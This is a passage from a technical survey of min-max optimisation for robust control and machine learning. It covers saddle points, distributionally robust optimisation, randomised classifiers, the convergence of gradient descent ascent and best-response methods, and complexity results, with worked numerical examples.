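In the one-step example the designer chooses the correction directly. Usually the designer chooses the parameters of a feedback rule, and the cost is not convex in those parameters even when the system is linear. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2024), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II*, explain why local search can nevertheless succeed. They start from a function of two positive variables,

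f(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 1)²

The function (x₂/x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 1)² is not convex in x₁ and x₂, but substituting a = x₂/x₁ and b = x₂ turns it into the convex function (a − 2)² + (b − 1)². This change of variables is smooth and invertible, so it creates no new stationary points, and the original function's only stationary point is its global minimum at (x₁, x₂) = (1/2, 1). Standard control problems need extra variables before such a change works. Controllers for which the construction fails are called degenerate, and the guarantees do not cover them.

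Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises the average cost under random noise when the controller receives only noisy measurements. The problem has no adversary, so a global minimum is the best controller on average but may not be robust. Zheng and Tang (2026) proved in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that every local minimum is global if the controller has as many internal states as the system. Some stationary points have a higher cost than the global minimum, but a small change to the controller can always lower it.

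This guarantee does not hold for smaller controllers. Zheng and Tang give a two-state system for which one-state controllers have a local minimum with an objective value of about 17.97, while the best one-state controller achieves about 7.44. Adding a stable internal state, disconnected from everything else, to the controller at the local minimum leaves the value at 17.97, but for almost every decay rate of the new state, small changes to the enlarged controller can then lower it.

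H-infinity control minimises the worst case over frequencies, so its objective is F itself. F can have kinks where several frequencies are equally harmful, so the theorems use Clarke stationary points. At such a point, some weighted average of the limits of nearby gradients is zero. An adversary that randomises over the equally harmful frequencies cancels the gradients in the same way.

When the controller sees the full state, every Clarke stationary controller is globally optimal. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) credit this result to Guo and Hu in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023) proved in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* that Clarke stationary controllers that see only measurements are also globally optimal if they are non-degenerate. They expect many suboptimal stationary points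 among the degenerate controllers. They also conjecture that a stationary controller without redundant internal states is never degenerate, but they could prove this only for LQG, not for H-infinity.

An algorithm usually stops near a stationary point, not exactly at one. Soleymani and Jaillet show that, within a bounded region of non-degenerate controllers, a controller's cost exceeds the lowest cost in that region by at most a constant times its distance from stationarity. Neither result rules out a bad local minimum among degenerate H-infinity controllers, whereas Zheng and Tang's theorem covers all full-size LQG controllers.

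These H-infinity theorems also assume a known linear system, so the adversary controls only the disturbance. In *Optimal H∞ Control Design under Model Information Limitations and State Measurement Constraints*, Farokhi, Sandberg and Johansson (2013) also let the adversary choose the system's physical parameters, and they search for a local saddle point. They call it evident that the global minimax solution is a saddle point but give no proof, and the hard-limit example shows that this is false in general. They do acknowledge that their assumptions are necessary but not sufficient for a saddle point.

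### Adversaries that reweight the data

In DRO the adversary chooses a probability distribution, which is already a randomised strategy, and the average loss is linear in that distribution. If the loss is also convex in x, as in linear or logistic regression, and the sets meet the conditions of the minimax theorem, there is a global saddle point. But it is never strict in the sense of the curvature test, because linearity makes H_yy zero.

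Take two groups with losses x² and (x − 1)², where the first supplies 90% of the data. Ordinary training (ERM) minimises 0.9x² + 0.1(x − 1)², which gives x = 0.1. The minority group's loss is then 0.81. In group DRO the adversary puts weight q on the first group:

f(x, q) = q x² + (1 − q)(x − 1)²

The best design against a fixed q is x = 1 − q, which has a loss of q(1 − q). The adversary maximizes this loss by choosing q = 1/2, so the saddle point has x = 0.5, equal weights and a loss of 0.25.

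At x = 0.5 both groups have the same loss, so every weighting is a worst case. Only equal weights make x = 0.5 the designer's best reply. With 90/10 weights, the loss at x = 0.5 is still 0.25, but the designer would prefer x = 0.1. Because the loss at x = 0.5 does not change with the weights, H_yy has no inverse, and the matrix S from the local minimax test, which requires that inverse, does not exist. Theorems that assume a strict saddle point therefore do not cover plain group DRO.

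A penalty for departing from the training shares makes the saddle point strict. Subtracting (q − 0.9)² from f gives a curvature of −2 in q and moves the solution towards ERM:

| Method | Weight on majority | x | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DRO with penalty | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

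The strict saddle point has nearly twice the worst-group loss of the flat one. Curvature makes a saddle point easier to analyse, but here the designer adds curvature by weakening the adversary.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and the guarantee then disappears. Suppose the two losses level off for large errors:

x²/(x² + 0.1) and (x − 1)²/((x − 1)² + 0.1)

The robust design is still x = 0.5, where both losses are 0.71, but the function has no local saddle point. Only equal weights cancel the slopes at x = 0.5. Each loss now curves downwards there, so with equal weights this design is a local maximum of the weighted loss, and the designer would do better by moving to either side and serving one group well. At any other x, the adversary puts all its weight on the group with the higher loss, and the designer then moves towards that group.

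Very large networks can have a saddle point for a less useful reason. If losses can't be negative and a network reaches zero loss on every training example, it forms a global saddle point with every weighting of the groups. Ordinary training can also find such a network, and we can't infer its loss on new data from the saddle point.

### Penalised changes to the inputs

An adversary that perturbs inputs usually faces a nonconcave problem, because a network's loss can rise and fall several times within the size limit. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi made the problem easier by charging the adversary for distance. According to Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, their formulation limits how far the data distribution moves as a whole, whereas standard attacks limit each input separately. With a price γ, the adversary's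 problem for one input z and change δ is to maximise

loss(x; z + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose the loss has curvature at most L in every direction of the input. The penalty adds curvature −γ in every direction, so the total is at most L − γ. If γ > L, the problem is strongly concave and has a single maximum, which gradient ascent can find. The threshold in the one-step control problem comes from the same condition. The cost has curvature 2 in w and the penalty adds −2g, so the total is negative when g > 1.

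This protection covers only small shifts. At the adversary's maximum, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, γδ. If the slope of the loss never exceeds M, the adversary moves each input by at most M/γ, which is less than M/L because γ > L. With M = 1 and L = 10, every input moves by less than 0.1. In the control example, the push at the saddle point is 1/(2g − 1), which is below 1 for every g above the threshold, so no penalty above the threshold prepares the controller for a push of 2.

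Protecting against larger shifts requires a lower γ, and once γ falls below L, the adversary's problem may again have several local maxima. Networks with ReLU units have no finite L because their output has kinks.

Strong concavity in y also does not guarantee a saddle point, because the loss may be nonconvex in x. The earlier loss −x² + 5xy − y² is strongly concave in y, but its robust design x = 0 is not part of a saddle point. The penalty does guarantee that each x has a single worst case, so every local minimum of F is part of a local minimax point.

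### Randomised classifiers

Pinot and colleagues studied a game in which one player chooses a classifier to minimise the error rate and an adversary can move each input a short distance. They assumed two labels, both of which can occur anywhere in the input space, and classifiers that take the sign of a continuous function. The adversary incurs a small penalty, either for the share of inputs it changes or for the average distance it moves them. Under these assumptions, they proved that the game has no equilibrium unless at least one player randomises.

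The reason is easiest to see when the adversary is penalized for each input it changes. Its best attack moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This moves all the positive examples out of a strip beside the boundary, so any negative examples that naturally occur there become the majority. The classifier's best response is to relabel the strip as negative, which moves the boundary and makes the old attack a poor one.

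This result depends on the penalty. Without it, the adversary has no reason to avoid pointless changes, and Pinot and colleagues show an equilibrium for two bell-shaped classes in which the adversary pushes every input towards the boundary and the best boundary does not move. They conclude that no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack. A deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case error, since a design can minimise F without being part of a saddle point.

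*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what randomising can achieve. Half the data points are labelled negative and lie at 0. The other half are labelled positive and are split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything above 1/2 positive. Each has an error rate of 1/4 without an attack and 1 under attack.

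If the defender tosses a coin between the two classifiers, the error rate under attack falls to 3/4. The adversary can still make both classifiers miss the positive examples by moving them to 0, but it has to move each negative example to −1 or to 1, and each move fools only one of the classifiers. If the adversary also tosses a coin between these two moves, the strategies form an equilibrium, provided the defender has no other classifiers to choose from. A rule that labels every example negative would have an error rate of 1/2 under any attack, which is better than 3/4.

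Their general theorem lets the defender randomise over a whole family of classifiers, such as all settings of a network's weights. The loss must be non-negative and bounded, and it must satisfy a weak continuity condition in the input. The error rate of a network with continuous activations satisfies this condition. Because both sides choose distributions and the expected loss is linear in each, the loss need not be convex in the network's weights. Under these conditions, the game has the same value whichever side moves first. The adversary always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one, in which case the equilibrium is approximate. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different version of the game and to a regularised version.

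Randomizing helps the defender only if the adversary must choose its attack before the classifier is drawn. An adversary that can see which classifier was drawn can attack it as if the defender had not randomized. The guarantee also applies only to the expected loss. In the example with losses that level off, tossing a coin between a design near 0 and one near 1 lowers each group's expected loss from 0.71 to about 0.45, but whichever design is drawn, one of the groups has a loss of about 0.91.

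## What is proved about finding one

Even when a loss has a saddle point, an algorithm may never reach it. Mathematicians have proved where several algorithms can converge, but most of these proofs cover only behavior near a solution or losses whose shape makes them easier to analyze.

### Why gradient descent ascent circles

On the earlier loss f(x, y) = xy, gradient descent ascent (GDA) spirals away from the saddle point at (0, 0). Suppose the pair starts at (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. Since x is positive, the adversary gains by raising y, and the pair moves to (1, 0.1). Now y is positive, so the designer gains by lowering x, and the next pair is (0.99, 0.2). After about 16 steps x reaches zero, but y is then slightly above 1, so x keeps falling. Once x is negative, y starts to fall too. A full circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther from the saddle point than it began. With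 a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by only 3% per circuit.

To predict whether GDA settles at a given point, Jin and colleagues study the motion near it. Let the step size be η for y and η/r for x, so that the adversary moves r times as fast for the same slope. At a point (x*, y*) where both gradients are zero, write p = x − x* and q = y − y*. For very small steps, GDA approximately follows

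dp/dt = −(H_xx p + H_xy q)/r

dq/dt = H_yx p + H_yy q

The coefficients on the right form a matrix called the Jacobian. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small deviations die out and the point is stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost every small deviation grows. For xy the eigenvalues are ±i/√r, with real part zero, so a faster adversary does not stop the circling.

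When x and y are scalars, a point is stable exactly when

H_yy < H_xx/r and H_xy² > H_xx H_yy

A strict saddle point has H_xx > 0 and H_yy < 0, so it passes for every r. The same is true in higher dimensions, and a weighted distance from the point shows why. Let D = r‖p‖² + ‖q‖². Its rate of change is

dD/dt = −2pᵀH_xx p + 2qᵀH_yy q

The mixed terms cancel because the other player loses whatever one player gains from the interaction. Both remaining terms are negative at a strict saddle, so D shrinks. Jin and colleagues credit the case r = 1 to earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Daskalakis and Panageas.

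This guarantee is local and assumes small steps. In the one-step control example with a penalty of 2, GDA with both step sizes equal to η converges only if η is below 0.5.

### False limits and a faster adversary

GDA can also converge to points that are not saddle points. One is the false solution (−1.5, 2) of the control example with a penalty of 0.75. There H_xx = 4, H_yy = 0.5 and H_xy = 2, so the point is stable whenever r is below 8. With equal step sizes of 0.1, GDA converges to it from any starting pair. The cost at that point is 1.5, but the controller's worst-case cost is unbounded. With r = 10, the point is unstable and the push grows without bound, as it should.

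In other cases it is useful that GDA can converge to points that are not saddle points. For the loss −x² + 5xy − y², GDA finds the robust design x = 0 whenever r is above 1, although the loss has only a local minimax point there, not a saddle point. In general, if x and y are scalars and the loss curves downwards in both at a local minimax point, GDA converges to that point only if r exceeds the ratio of the curvature in x to the curvature in y.

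Both examples improve with a larger r, and the two equations of motion explain why. When r is very large, y settles before x has moved noticeably. It settles only if H_yy is negative definite, and it then stays close to the local best reply q = −H_yy⁻¹H_yx p. Substituting this reply into the equation for p gives

dp/dt = −S p/r

where S is the matrix that measures curvature after the adversary's reply. So x settles only if S is positive definite. The two conditions together are exactly the test for a strict local minimax point.

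Jin and colleagues prove that, as r goes to infinity, the stable points of GDA are the strict local minimax points, except possibly where H_yy has no inverse. Plain group DRO is one of these possible exceptions, so the theorem does not guarantee that its robust solution is stable. In the earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)², the Jacobian still shows that the robust solution is stable for every r.

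No fixed ratio works for every loss. Jin and colleagues show that for any r there is a function with a strict local minimax point that GDA cannot settle at, and another where GDA has a stable point that is not a local solution for either order of play. For a given strict local minimax point, however, some finite ratio is enough for GDA to settle there, and *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) develops the convergence theory for finite ratios. An engineer rarely knows the curvatures that determine this ratio, and choosing a very large r to be safe slows x in proportion.

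A faster adversary also doesn't find worst cases that lie far away, because it only climbs to the nearest peak more quickly, even if a higher one lies farther off. In the two-cluster example, (0, −1) is a strict saddle point, so it is stable for every r, even though its loss of 0 is false.

### Moving part of the way to a best response

Akimoto and colleagues replace the gradients with best responses. One ordinary optimiser searches for the best design x̃ against the current y, and another searches for the worst condition ỹ against the current x. They call these optimisers oracles. The method then moves each player a fraction η of the way:

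x ← x + η(x̃ − x)

y ← y + η(ỹ − y)

It may seem natural to set η = 1 and let each side play its full best response, but this can diverge even on a simple loss. Take

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y²

with a and c positive, so that (0, 0) is a strict global saddle point. The best responses are x̃ = −(b/a)y and ỹ = (b/c)x, and one round gives

x ← (1 − η)x − η(b/a)y

y ← (1 − η)y + η(b/c)x

Measure the distance from the saddle point by ax² + cy². Inserting the new x and y makes the cross terms cancel, and the round multiplies this quantity by

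(1 − η)² + η²b²/(ac)

The pair approaches the saddle point only if this factor is below 1, which means

η < 2ac/(ac + b²)

With a = c = 1 and b = 2, the limit on η is 0.4. At η = 0.4, the pair circles (0, 0) at a constant distance. At η = 1, it goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (−4, 0), doubling its distance from (0, 0) every round. Convergence is fastest at half the limit, η = 0.2, where the squared distance is multiplied by 0.8 every round. Akimoto and colleagues point out that two earlier methods correspond to η = 1, so they fail on losses like this one.

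Dividing the top and bottom of the step limit by c gives 2H_xx/S, so the step must be smaller when the adversary's reply adds more curvature to the worst-case objective. In the control example with a penalty of g, the limit is 4(g − 1)/(2g − 1). Lowering g prepares the controller for larger disturbances, but it also lowers this limit, which makes the saddle point slower to find. The limit is 4/3 at g = 2, so full best responses converge, but it is only 1/3 at g = 1.1 and falls to zero as g approaches 1.

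Akimoto and colleagues prove a more general convergence theorem under strong assumptions. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable, strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y everywhere, and both variables must be unconstrained. Each oracle must achieve at least a fraction 1 − ε of the available improvement. If ε and η are both small enough, the suboptimality gap shrinks by at least a constant factor every round, from any starting point.

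The accuracy requirement can be demanding. For a = c = 1 and b = 2, the theorem requires ε below 0.2, so each oracle must achieve more than 80% of the possible improvement. If the oracles achieve 95%, the theorem guarantees convergence only for η below about 0.13, a third of the limit with perfect oracles.

The theorem covers only losses whose sole local saddle point is the global one. This excludes most simulators, including, as Akimoto and colleagues say, their ship-berthing problem. A weaker property holds more widely. If each oracle finds an improvement whenever one exists nearby, the method can stop only at a local saddle point. It would therefore leave the false limit (−1.5, 2), where there is always a worse push nearby, but it would also leave the robust design of −x² + 5xy − y², which is not a local saddle point.

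Nobody knows the right η for a black-box simulator, so the algorithm adjusts it during the search. It picks a candidate, which is either the current value, one 10% larger or one about 10% smaller, then runs a few rounds with it and estimates how quickly the gap shrinks. It adopts the candidate if the gap shrinks at least as fast as it did with the current value, and cuts η by about a quarter if neither value shrinks the gap.

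Akimoto and colleagues add two safeguards for losses with no saddle point or with several. The algorithm keeps an archive of harmful conditions, and the designer's oracle minimises the largest loss over the archive and the current y. When the loss is xy and both variables lie between −1 and 1, an archive with one positive and one negative y makes x = 0 the best design and ends the cycling. The algorithm also restarts after finding an apparent saddle point, and returns the candidate with the lowest loss against the whole archive.

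In the two-cluster example, these safeguards could correct the error that makes a plain saddle search fail. Once the archive contains both y = −1 and y = 1, the designer's oracle minimises the larger of x² and (x + 1)², which gives the robust design x = −1/2. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the archive, the restarts or the adjustment of η, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### Steps that use curvature

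GDA stops at false limits because it uses only slopes. At (−1.5, 2) in the control example, both slopes are zero, but the cost curves upwards as a function of the push, so the adversary could raise it by moving in either direction. A curvature-exploiting method also moves a player along directions where the second derivative has the wrong sign. According to Jin and colleagues, groups led by Adolphs in 2018 and Mazumdar in 2019 proposed second-derivative methods of this general kind whose stable points are exactly the local saddle points. Such methods rule out the false limit, but they also rule out robust designs at local minimax points that are not local saddle points.

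Newton's method also uses second derivatives, but in its plain form it makes the problem worse. It fits a quadratic to the loss and jumps to the point where the quadratic's gradient is zero, whether that point is a minimum, a maximum or neither. Because the control example is quadratic, the method would reach (−1.5, 2) in one step from any starting point. *Newton and interior-point methods for (constrained) nonconvex-nonconcave minmax optimization* (Chinchilla, Yang and Hespanha, 2022) gives an example of the same fault in ordinary minimisation. For x³ − 3x, Newton's method converges to the local minimum at 1 from any positive start, but to the local maximum at −1 from any negative start.

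The proposed remedy for minimisation is to add a positive amount to the second derivative whenever it is not positive. The local maximum then repels the search, which reaches the local minimum from any start above −1. From any start below −1, the search heads towards minus infinity, where the function has no lower bound.

For min-max problems, Chinchilla and colleagues adjust the second derivatives so that each quadratic approximation has a finite min-max solution. At the false limit in the control example, this means changing the curvature in w from 0.5 to a negative value. They show that, unlike in minimisation, this adjustment alone is not sufficient, and derive further conditions that make local minimax points stable and all other resting points unstable. An interior-point version extends the result to constrained problems. The instability guarantee can change what a controller does.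 In their pursuit-evasion problem, the evader fails to escape if the algorithm lacks this guarantee.

The guarantee is still only local. If the method converges, it has found a local minimax point, but it might not converge. Chinchilla and colleagues describe three related second-order methods (follow the ridge, total gradient descent ascent and complete Newton) that, under some conditions, also converge only to local minimax points. None of the three includes a way to adjust the second derivatives when the search is far from a solution.

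### A near-exact worst case at every step

The methods so far update both players together. Jin and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that works directly on the worst-case objective F. At each step it finds a condition y whose loss is within a tolerance τ of the maximum for the current x, then moves x down the gradient of f at that y. After T further steps it returns one of the designs it visited, chosen at random.

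F can have kinks, so a small gradient is not a usable measure of progress. Jin and colleagues measure progress on a smoothed version instead,

F_s(x) = min over x′ of [ F(x′) + ℓ‖x − x′‖² ]

where ℓ limits how quickly the gradient of f can change. If F_s has a small gradient at x, then x is close to a point where F is nearly stationary. At a kink this means that some average of the slopes on either side is nearly zero.

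Their theorem assumes that f is smooth and that its slope has an upper limit. With a suitable step size, the expected squared gradient of F_s at the returned design is at most

C/√(T + 1) + 4ℓτ

where C depends on the loss and the starting point. The first term falls slowly, since halving the gradient takes about 16 times as many steps. The second does not fall at all, because errors in the inner maximisation put a floor under the guarantee.

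Unlike a saddle search, this algorithm can find the robust design in the two-cluster example. When x is above −1/2, the worst condition is near y = 1, so the step lowers x. The step raises x when it is below −1/2, because the worst condition is then near y = −1. Eventually x moves back and forth across the kink at −1/2, and smaller step sizes make these moves smaller.

The theorem doesn't require concavity in y, but the inner search must come within τ of the global maximum at every step. If the search always stopped at the nearby peak around y = −1, the same algorithm would move towards x = 0. Adversarial training of neural networks has the same structure but replaces the near-exact maximiser with a few steps of gradient ascent, so the theorem applies only to the extent that those steps come close to the true worst case. Even then, a nearly stationary point of F need not be a local minimum.

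### How hard the general problem is

In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis study pairs at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. How hard it is to find such a pair depends on δ. If δ is tiny compared with ε, every pair qualifies. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole constraint set, there may be no such pair, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

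The main results concern values of δ below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Over such a short distance, curvature can add less than ε to a player's gain, so only the slopes matter. A qualifying pair then always exists. Finding one is equivalent to finding an approximate fixed point of projected GDA, which moves each variable back into its allowed range after every step.

This is a weaker target than a local saddle point. For the loss (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1, L is 4. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.09, the pair (0.9, 0.9) qualifies, because the adversary can gain only 0.0081 by moving y by 0.09. But y = 0.9 is the least harmful condition for the design x = 0.9, which has a worst-case loss of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for the robust design x = 0.5.

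The hardness results described earlier apply even to this weak target. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the 2020 result to bilinear losses with coupled constraints, where the values allowed for y depend on x. For separate constraints, the usual case in robustness, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) added a hardness result with only one variable per player in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*.

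| Work | Constraints | Solution concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* | Coupled | Approximate local min-max pair with small δ | PPAD-complete, and exponentially many queries |
| *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* | Coupled, and different for each player | Local min-max solution | PPAD-hard even for bilinear losses |
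| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | Separate | Approximate first-order stationary pair | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | Separate | Approximate first-order stationary pair | Exponentially many queries |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | Separate | Approximate first-order stationary pair | PPAD-hard for quadratics with no squared variables and each variable in at most three terms |
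| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | Separate, one variable per player | Approximate fixed point of projected GDA | CLS-hard, and at least on the order of 1/√ε queries for deterministic algorithms |

The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the constraints couple x and y. With coupled constraints, the 2020 lower bound holds even when the loss is concave in y, as Bernasconi and colleagues note. With separate constraints, if the loss is nonconvex in x but concave in y, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and 1/ε. Group DRO with a smooth neural network belongs to this easier class because its loss is linear in the group weights. The approximate local solution found with these queries may still be a poor design.

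The proof for coupled constraints forces x and y to stay close together, so that a stationary pair encodes the solution of another hard problem. This fails when the constraints are separate, because the players' goals are opposed and one moves away whenever the other copies its position. Bernasconi and Castiglioni get around this by building a loss from two hard problems. The distances between certain components of x and y represent the bits of a logic circuit. If every bit is consistent, the stationary pair solves the circuit problem. Otherwise, x and y are close together in the components that represent a wrong bit, and the pair solves the other problem.

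Local minimax points and local saddle points are both first-order stationary pairs, so a fast method that found either kind for every loss would contradict these results. But the hard losses need not have any saddle points, so the results do not establish how hard it is to find a saddle point when the loss has one.

The October result shows that the problem can be hard even with few variables, but the hardness it proves is much milder. CLS is a class of problems that includes finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation to many digits of accuracy. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS has a fast algorithm. Their query bound grows only tenfold when the required accuracy improves a hundredfold. With one variable per player, a grid of on the order of 1/ε² pairs is fine enough to always contain a solution.

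These worst-case results use losses constructed to be hard. For example, Kalavasis and colleagues prove their query bound by constructing a separate loss for each deterministic algorithm that makes it slow. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a fundamental reason why adversarial training often fails in practice. Their theorem makes this possible but does not establish it, since nobody has shown that the losses of real networks contain anything like the circuits in the proof. The June result weakens the objection that hard losses must be complicated functions, because its losses are quadratic, but they still use many variables to encode a circuit. A particular simulator or network may have structure that makes the search easy, as many linear control problems do. GDA with small steps also still converges once it is close enough to a strict saddle point.

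## Proven guarantees for unseen distributions

Suppose a search has succeeded and the designer has a design x with a known worst-case loss F(x). The earlier bound f(x, y_real) ≤ F(x) also holds in DRO, where y is a distribution. If new data follow a distribution Q_new in the uncertainty set, then

average loss of x under Q_new ≤ F(x)

The guarantee requires no data from Q_new. But it bounds only the average error, so a model with a guaranteed error rate of 10% may still get every case in some small group wrong.

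The bound weakens gradually as more of the new data comes from outside the set. If the loss never exceeds B, and a fraction a of new cases comes from a distribution outside the set while the rest come from one inside it, the average loss is at most (1 − a)F(x) + aB. With F(x) = 0.2, B = 1 and a = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

### Why a local maximum gives no bound

Suppose every training example sits at z = 0 and the adversary can move the examples by an average distance of 1. For a given design, the loss is 0 at z = 0, peaks at 1 when z = 1 and at 6 when z = 3, and never exceeds 2|z|. A gradient search can move every example to z = 1 and stop there, giving an estimated worst-case loss of 1. Moving a third of the examples to z = 3 and leaving the rest in place uses the same average distance but gives an average loss of 2. New data could follow this second distribution, which is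 also in the adversary's set, and their average loss would then be twice the reported "bound".

The gradient search over examples' positions fails because it moves each example in small steps. A local maximum over distributions would be global, since the average loss is linear in the distribution and the set of distributions is convex. But a small change to a distribution can move a few examples a long way, and the search does not check such changes. An adversary that only changes the examples' weights does not have this problem.

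A designer who cannot find the maximum can use any proven upper limit on F(x) instead. Here the loss is at most 2|z| and the average distance is at most 1, so the average loss cannot exceed 2.

### What different sets cover

An f-divergence ball limits how much the adversary can change the proportions of the data. Let r be the factor by which the adversary multiplies an outcome's probability. The divergence is the average of φ(r) over the training distribution, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The Pearson divergence uses φ(r) = (r − 1)², and the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses φ(r) = r log r.

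An outcome with zero probability in the training data stays at zero whatever r is. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) points out that the resulting classifier is therefore robust only to a reweighting of the training data. If an autopilot's training record contains winds of up to 15 metres per second, no f-divergence ball around that record contains a distribution in which winds reach 20. Because wind speed varies continuously, the ball doesn't even contain the distribution that produced the record. Guarantees for that distribution need a separate statistical argument.

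A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move data. The basic version, Wasserstein-1, limits the average distance moved. If the data are daily wind speeds and the limit is 1 metre per second, the ball includes a climate in which every day is windier by 1 metre per second, and one in which a fifth of the days are windier by 5 metres per second.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) notes that this freedom can make the worst case infinite for losses that grow faster than linearly. Moving a share ρ/d of the data by a distance d uses an average distance of ρ. With a squared loss, this adds roughly (ρ/d) · d² = ρd, which has no limit as d grows. If the loss is convex with a limited slope and the model is linear, the worst case is finite, and minimising it is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of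 the parameters, so the designer doesn't need to search for a saddle point.

Group mixtures cover any change in the shares of known groups, but they exclude new groups and changes within a group. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, object that the designer can't adjust how conservative this set is, because it always includes every known group, even an outlier. Another option is to intersect Wasserstein balls around several known distributions, which keeps only distributions close to all of them. That set is less conservative, but it requires a radius for each ball, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of balls.

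### How large the set should be

For the Pearson divergence with a small enough radius δ, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √δ · standard deviation of the loss

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) derives this formula for groups, and the same algebra works for individual examples. The paper also distinguishes two uses of the radius δ. Earlier work shrinks δ in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, to protect against an unrepresentative training sample. But δ has to stay fixed to protect against a real change in the distribution.

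Suppose a non-negative loss has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Radius δ | Worst-case loss, N = 100 | Worst-case loss, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/N, for sampling error | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 0.25, for real shift | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The shrinking radius gives almost no protection against real shift. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, changing its share to q produces a Pearson divergence of (q − 0.1)²/0.09. At N = 10,000, the radius 4/N covers a minority share of up to 10.6%, whereas covering a 50% share requires a radius of about 1.78.

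More training data cannot show how far the distribution will shift in future, so the radius chosen for real shift is an assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both terms of the formula on held-out data and choosing δ to balance them. The estimates show what the designer gives up by being cautious, but not whether the set contains the next distribution. A Wasserstein radius has the same problem, and Li, Xu and colleagues note that the prior knowledge needed to set one is hard to obtain.

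Errors in the training data are a separate problem, and a larger radius can make it worse. An f-divergence adversary puts extra weight on the examples with the highest losses, some of which may have wrong labels. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas therefore treat corrupted training data separately from later shift. They consider linear models whose loss is convex with a limited slope, and assume that the clean inputs have a bounded covariance. When a share ε of the training data is corrupt, they can solve the Wasserstein problem for the clean distribution to within an error proportional to √ε.

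### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that an f-divergence adversary cannot change which of two classifiers is better by this measure, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. All mistakes count equally, so the adversary does best by raising the weight of every mistake by the same factor. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate R. For the Pearson divergence it is

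R + √(δR(1 − R))

until it reaches 1. With δ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst case of 31%, and 20% gives 48%. A designer who picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate therefore also picks the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

Training normally minimises a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, for which the results are weaker. If the designer knows the true training distribution and can choose any classifier, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. With limited data and a model that outputs one number, every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. DRO and ordinary training with the original loss can therefore produce different classifiers, but the steeper loss mainly makes the DRO classifier more sensitive to outliers. In regression,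 where training and testing use the same loss, the steeper loss may bring real robustness.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose giving the adversary one weight per group instead of one per example. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, allowing the class proportions to change. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training and f-divergence DRO both had a worst-case error rate of 30.4%. The group version cut this to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. It improved the worst case on seven of the eight datasets. The test reweighted held-out data within the same kind of uncertainty set as in training, so it shows that the protection carries over to new examples, but not whether it carries over to an unforeseen shift.

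Group weights can also lose their effect if the model is large enough to fit every training example. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study methods, including group DRO, that repeatedly minimise a weighted average of the training losses and may change the weights during training. A model with zero loss on every example forms a saddle point with any weighting, and they determine which of these models training reaches.

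In a linear model with a squared loss, each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Weighting the examples differently changes the multiples, but the total change is still a linear combination of the inputs. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example. For instance, suppose three parameters start at zero and the training inputs are (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and (0, 1, 1) with target 0. Training ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), the only combination that fits both examples, whether the second example carries 10% of the weight or 90%.

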